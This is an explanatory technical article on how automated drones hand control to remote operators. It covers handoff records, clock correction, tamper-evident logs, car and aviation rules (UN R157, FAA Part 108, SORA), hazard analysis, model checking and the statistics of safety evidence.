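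Records need to include the software's settings because two copies of the same version can behave differently, especially if the software learns. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes an automated co-pilot that learned when a pilot wanted alerts about position errors during landing. The preferences it learned settled after about 35 practice trials with a scripted pilot, but their final values could depend on the starting values. Two aircraft with identical software could therefore end up with different triggers.

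### One handoff written out

This record covers the traffic conflict described earlier, in which the cargo drone flies at 120 knots and the light aircraft at 160. All its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and operator | CARGO 12; operator 7 at station B; no other requests waiting |
| Software | Aircraft 4.2.1; station 3.8.0; traffic settings file 19 |
| Trigger | 14:05:00.0. Light aircraft head-on at the same height, 7.0 nautical miles away, closing at 280 knots; position 1 s old |
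| Authority | Autopilot flying throughout; operator chooses the manoeuvre until 14:05:32.0 |
| Request 412 | Sent 14:05:00.1; received 14:05:01.1; on screen 14:05:01.3; screenshots stored |
| Options shown | Right turn of 70°, or climb to 7,000 ft; left turn ruled out by high ground; answer by 14:05:31.0 |
| Operator's actions | Called the controller 14:05:09.0; received clearance 14:05:16.5; pressed SEND 14:05:18.3 |
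| Answer | Reached the aircraft 14:05:19.3; genuine, in time and still safe |
| Manoeuvre | Turn began 14:05:19.5 and ended 14:05:42.8 |
| Default action | Hold course, then fly the resolution advisory; not used |
| Outcome | Passed 2.2 nautical miles apart at 14:06:32; turn began 12.5 s before the latest safe moment |
| Clocks | Station clock 0.2 s fast; ground times corrected |

The aircraft began to turn 19.5 seconds after the trigger. The request took 1.3 seconds to reach the screen, the operator took 17 seconds to answer, and the answer took another 1.2 seconds to take effect. The operator spent 7.5 of those 17 seconds talking to the controller. If the company had logged only the trigger and the turn, the operator would appear to have taken the whole 19.5 seconds to respond.

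### Making the clocks agree

If the station's clock is three seconds fast, an operator who presses SEND at 14:05:30, one second before the deadline, is recorded as pressing it at 14:05:33. The log then wrongly shows that the operator was late.

Satellite navigation supplies accurate time, so the simplest remedy is a receiver at each end. The aircraft can also check the station's clock over the command link. It sends a message at time t₁ on its own clock. The station receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on the station's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ on the aircraft's clock. The station is ahead by

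offset = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

If the four times are 0, 4.0, 4.2 and 2.2 seconds, the offset is 3 seconds. The formula assumes that the message and the reply take equally long. If one takes 0.5 seconds and the other 1.5 seconds, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 seconds. An error that size hardly matters for a drone hovering over a blocked landing site, but it could affect whether an answer to a traffic alert is judged late.

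The record should keep the original times, the corrected times, and the size of the correction. Otherwise, nobody can undo a bad correction.

### Missing data and tampering

When the link fails, the ground stops receiving data at the moment an investigator will care about most. The aircraft and the ground therefore each need their own log, and the company can merge the two after landing. Numbering the entries makes it possible to tell missing records from periods when nothing happened. If a log skips from entry 118 to entry 121, two entries are missing.

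The records cannot be merged if the aircraft sinks. To prepare for that, the aircraft's regular announcement of who is in control can also include details such as the open request, its deadline and the next default action. The station would then have the aircraft's last plan, even if it never receives a report of what the aircraft did.

The company that keeps the log may also be the party at fault, so later changes to the log should be detectable. A hash chain does this by giving each entry a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Changing the time of one button press changes that entry's code and every code after it. Someone with full access to the computer could recalculate all the codes, so the company should send the latest one to an outsider, such as an insurer, after each flight. The code reveals nothing about the flight, but an altered log will no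 longer match it. These measures don't detect entries that were false when the software wrote them.

### Handoffs that worked by luck

A flight can end safely even when a handoff fails, so a company that counts only collisions and losses of well clear can miss failed handoffs. If the operator of CARGO 12 had never looked up and the automatic avoidance had also failed, the light aircraft's pilot might still have happened to turn away, and such a company would have found nothing to investigate.

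To find such cases, the company can replay each handoff in simulation under less lucky conditions. In one replay the other aircraft flies straight on, in another the operator answers as slowly as the slowest one in twenty, and in a third nobody answers. If the aircraft gets into trouble in a replay the protocol should have been able to handle, the original event was a near miss. These replays need the raw sensor data, which is another reason to store that data.

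The Predator B crash near Nogales shows why near misses are worth recording. A Coast Guard crew seemed to have recovered when they restarted their engine in July 2004, but the design that had cut off their fuel caused the Nogales crash 21 months later.

Neogi and colleagues describe a version of the same problem that is harder to notice. People usually soon notice the consequences of putting off a task, but they usually notice nothing when they skip a check while everything is going well. A record of which checks the operator made, and when, would at least show that the operator was skipping checks.

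### How UN Regulation 157 handles the same problem in cars

Car rules already combine a timed request, a default action and a record. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers approval of systems that steer a car and control its speed within a lane while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, minimal risk manoeuvres and data collection.

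The takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, works like this:

1. The car asks the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds.
2. Within four seconds, the car steps up the warning and adds one that the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and brings itself to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before doing so, but it may start at once after a severe failure.

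A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after it makes a non-urgent request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, stopping at the usual braking limit of 4 metres per second squared takes about 163 metres more. The system therefore needs more than half a kilometre of usable road each time it makes such a request. Most aircraft can't stop in this way, and a fixed-wing drone that circles because its operator hasn't answered keeps using fuel.

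The UNECE regulation also gets the driver's attention by requiring the car to suspend anything on its own displays that is unrelated to driving as soon as it issues a transition demand. A control station could also pause training videos and routine messages, but it should keep showing the other aircraft, because the operator may be halfway through helping one of them.

The car records each activation and deactivation, each transition demand and its reason, and each minimal risk manoeuvre. Every entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software in use. The regulation also requires protection against manipulation.

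This is a good minimum for aircraft, but it leaves out what the driver could see and how much time remained. One-second accuracy is also too coarse for a traffic alert, which may be answered with less than a second to spare. The regulation does not need to require a record of when a message left one machine and reached another, because the driver sits inside the car.

### What the US proposal would require

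The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes Part 108. Ryan reports that the final rule has been under White House regulatory review since 10 July 2026, so any of these details could change.

The proposal requires the company to have a flight coordinator who can intervene and procedures for losing communication with a drone. According to the FAA fact sheet, the company would also record each flight's time, path and purpose, and the names of the people assigned to it. These records would identify the coordinator on duty, but not whether the coordinator or the software was in control at a given second.

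Companies would have to report lost control or communication, unplanned landings, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, and property damage above $500. If a coordinator misses a drone's traffic request because they are helping another drone, and the first drone avoids the traffic by itself, the company might not have to report the missed request, even though this is the event a safety analyst would most like to know about.

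According to *Part 108 Explained*, a summary by the training company Pilot Institute, companies would report most such events within ten days and security events within 96 hours. Manufacturers would have to collect flight data and keep them for at least two years. Handoff records could be stored with these data if a standard defined their contents. Manufacturers would also publish how many aircraft one coordinator may supervise. They can measure how reliable their drones are, but a storm or a busy airport may affect how many aircraft a coordinator can handle more than reliability does, as the queue example showed.

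Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the model of drone they supervise. If a flight lasts half an hour and one flight in 1,000 needs a person, a trainee watching one drone at a time has about a 1% chance of seeing a real handoff request in those five hours. Companies will therefore need to stage handoffs in training, whatever the final rule requires.

The proposal's right-of-way rules also affect when a traffic trigger can fire. Ryan explains that over most areas away from airports, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. According to Pilot Institute's summary, drones would have to detect such aircraft themselves only over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, a drone could fly towards a light aircraft that is not broadcasting without any trigger firing, and its operator would get no request. The FAA reopened comments on these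 provisions in January 2026. A later report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

### What European and international rules leave open

The EU's drone regulation, 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation much as the international guidance does, as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. The definition sets no time limit, so an operator who receives control three seconds before a collision could count as able to intervene because the controls work, even if there is too little time to avoid the collision. How the definition applies to an ordinary flight that loses its link for ten minutes is also unclear.

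For operations above the lowest risk level, European companies commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), now in version 2.5, which was written by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The company rates the danger to people on the ground, based mainly on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the ratings give a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the company must provide stronger evidence about procedures, training, the command link and the control station.

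SORA does give times for part of a traffic handoff. Where the risk of meeting other aircraft is moderate, its annex on avoiding traffic calls for a display that lets the pilot decide within five seconds of being told about an aircraft, and for the command to take effect within three. The pilots in Fern's analysis took an average of 9.6 to 20.7 seconds after a caution alert to start entering a command. They often used that time to call a controller or compare manoeuvres, so the figures do not measure the same thing, but a company that simply assumes its pilots will decide within five seconds will probably be wrong.

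The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for remotely piloted aircraft, due to apply from November 2026, are aimed at international flights under instrument flight rules. They assume that a licensed remote pilot is in charge throughout, though control can pass from one station to another, so they address handoffs between people more directly than handoffs between software and a person.

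| Rules | What they settle | What they largely leave to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Part 108 proposal | A coordinator who can intervene, a lost-link procedure, flight records, reports of certain events | The triggers, the time to answer, the contents of a request, the moment authority moves |
| EU regulation and SORA | Whether a pilot can intervene, how much evidence the risk calls for, some time limits for traffic | Time limits for other handoffs, what follows a rejection, the handoff record |
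| International standards | A responsible remote pilot, the command link, transfers between stations | Transfers between software and a pilot |
| UN Regulation 157 (cars) | A timed request, a safe stop, a record of each transfer | What the driver saw, how much time remained |

A company can comply with the aviation rules and still have a poor handoff protocol, so it has to build its own case that the protocol is safe.

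### Finding the ways a handoff can fail

Aircraft designers usually begin with a functional hazard analysis, which lists how each function could fail, how serious the failure would be and how the crew would respond. The crew's response is the weak part of the analysis for a remotely supervised aircraft. Neogi and colleagues argue that an analysis should not count on a pilot who lacks the time, situation awareness or practised skill to respond. They also report that aviation has no well-established industry guide for checking such assumptions about crews, although a standards committee began drafting reports on the subject after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

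For example, a designer might list "the operator turns the aircraft" as the remedy if automatic avoidance fails during a resolution advisory. When that happened in NASA's 2019 trial, the pilots used about half of the available time before sending a manoeuvre. With a ten-second link delay, they would have had almost no time left to turn. For an aircraft with that delay, the designer would have to record that no reliable remedy exists and make the failure less likely.

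Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for failures that occur even when every part works as designed. The analyst draws who controls what, then asks how each command could be unsafe:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example in a handoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The aircraft never sends a request because the failed sensor was also the trigger |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | A new station takes control with its altitude still set to 6,000 ft |
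| It comes too early, too late or out of order | An acceptance arrives after the default manoeuvre has begun |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The automation lets go before the operator's first command arrives |

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, found 377 possible causes for 110 high-priority unsafe commands and proposed 432 requirements to address them. After removing duplicates and setting priorities, it kept 124. It assigned 58 of these to the regulator, 40 to the landing sites and only 16 to the company flying the aircraft. A drone company may also find that most requirements fall to other organizations, since it can't fix a controller's missing lost-link plan by changing its own software.

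Ordinary STPA examines one command at a time, but many handoff failures involve a combination of commands. STPA-Teaming, an extension developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority between several controllers. It needs software support because there are so many combinations. If the automation and two operators can each either command a function or not, there are eight combinations, and only the three with exactly one party in charge are safe. With four functions, there are 4,096 combinations, of which 81 are safe.

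The same researchers looked at 101 pairings of controllers in aerospace systems, some in use and others only proposed. The systems not yet in service tended to share authority in more complicated ways. The set came mostly from research on teaming and may not be typical, but it suggests that experience with existing systems will be a poor guide to the new designs.

### Checking the switching logic

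A handoff protocol is a small set of states and rules, which makes it suitable for model checking. An engineer writes the protocol as a mathematical model, and a program explores every sequence of events that the model allows. The engineer also states what must always hold, such as:

- exactly one party commands each function
- an expired offer never transfers control
- every request ends in an answer or the default action.

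If any sequence breaks a rule, the model checker prints it. It is likely to find a race, in which the operator's acceptance arrives just as the deadline expires. One piece of software then gives the operator control while another starts the default manoeuvre, each as programmed. The model checker finds this fault by trying both orders of the two events. A test that sends an acceptance at a random moment in a 30-second window has about one chance in 3,000 of exposing it, if the events have to fall within ten milliseconds of each other.

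The model can also include a person. In work that Neogi and colleagues describe, a team led by Collins Aerospace modelled a pilot and an automated co-pilot together, wrote down what each part assumed about the others, and checked what happened when components failed. Having the assumptions in one place helped them find conflicts when they changed who did what. They also translated the co-pilot's program into a model checker's language and verified selected safety properties.

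The result applies only to the model, though. If the modelled operator always answers "accept" or "reject", the check won't cover an operator who presses the wrong aircraft's button. A group at Iowa State University found that if designers leave a dangerous scenario out of the model, a successful check can't be trusted as evidence of safety. Their extension of STPA looks for omissions in wrongly defined safety rules, poor models of the controlled process, and badly designed controllers. It should run before the model checker so that designers can fix the omissions first.

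### Testing with people and in flight

Simulation can show how people monitor a system as well as how fast they respond. A Pennsylvania State University group simulated a day of drone deliveries in which five electric aircraft made 60 flights. One aircraft had a worn battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when team members checked on one another. No arrangement caught the fault perfectly, and monitoring added to everyone's work. When the simulated agents became busy, they delayed checks until it was too late for them to help.

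Those agents were software, so the results show how a plan can go wrong but not how often real operators would fail. Measuring that failure rate requires trials with people. These trials should use the company's own control station and include long quiet periods, competing requests and unannounced faults.

The tests should also include some faults that no procedure covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major airline incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A company that tests only the handoffs it has planned for learns little about how well operators handle unforeseen faults, and handling those faults is the main reason for keeping a person involved.

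Flight trials then test conditions that a simulator gets wrong, such as a link that fades behind a hill, a controller who is busy with other aircraft, or sunlight on the screen. They produce few handoffs, so they are best used to check whether the delays and errors in the simulation match real ones. If the link delay is one second in the simulation but often six in flight, the company has to rerun the simulation with realistic delays before relying on its results.

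Neogi and colleagues suggest starting service with work that brings a large public benefit, such as firefighting or hurricane relief, because the people exposed to an unknown risk also stand to gain from the work. That is a fair ethical argument, but these flights are limited as evidence of safety in ordinary parcel delivery because they involve smoke, rescue helicopters and urgent decisions. A protocol that works over a wildfire might still fail on routine suburban deliveries because the operator is bored.

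### How many handoffs are enough

Suppose that each handoff fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent handoffs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 handoffs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 fail takes about 30,000 handoffs with no failures at all. Any failure along the way raises the total:

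| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Handoffs needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

If a company makes 1,000 flights a day and one in 1,000 needs a person, it would take 82 years to collect 30,000 real handoffs. Also counting the false requests from the detector described earlier would shorten this to about seven and a half years. False requests exercise the link, the display and the operator's attention, but seldom test whether the operator can solve a problem. Pooling records between companies would be faster, if their protocols and records are similar enough to combine.

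The formula also assumes that the handoffs are independent and alike. If a storm produces 24 requests at once, they share a cause, so they count for much less than 24 separate trials. Easy cases also can't substitute for hard ones. If 29,000 of the 30,000 handoffs concerned blocked landing sites and 1,000 concerned traffic, the limit for traffic would be about one in 330. A software update can also restart the count, unless the company can show that the update didn't change the handoff.

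Splitting the failure into parts reduces the number of trials needed. If the operator is late in fewer than one handoff in 20, and the default action then fails less than once in 500, the overall failure rate is below one in 10,000. Eight late answers in 300 realistic trials would support the first figure, and 1,500 default actions without a failure would support the second. The company can stage the default-action tests by leaving requests unanswered. The total is 1,800 trials instead of 30,000, although combining two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence.

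This shortcut multiplies the two rates, which gives a figure that is far too low when both failures have the same cause. For example, jamming can cut the command link, so the operator stays silent, and also block satellite navigation, so the return flight fails. The default action has to work in the situations that make operators late, so the 1,500 tests should include bad links, crowded airspace and several aircraft needing help at once.

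### Monitoring in service

Accidents are too rare to measure directly, so a company needs to track something more frequent, and late answers are a good choice. If 5% of answers are normally late, 200 handoffs should produce about ten late answers. Seventeen or more would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, so a count that high is worth investigating. If the true rate had doubled to 10%, this rule would detect the increase about four times in five.

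The time left before the deadline when each answer arrives is even more informative, because it can shrink for months before anyone is late. A company might find that the average has fallen from 12 seconds to 7 since it gave each operator ten more drones, and reverse the change without waiting for an accident. It should also track overrides, repeated requests and handoffs that failed in replay, and have a person review a sample of the handoffs that appeared to succeed.

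If the company disciplines operators for late answers, they may press ACCEPT early to protect their records, which would shorten response times but make decisions worse. The company can check for this by including bad recommendations in staged exercises. If operators answer faster but reject fewer of the bad recommendations, the protocol is probably becoming less safe.
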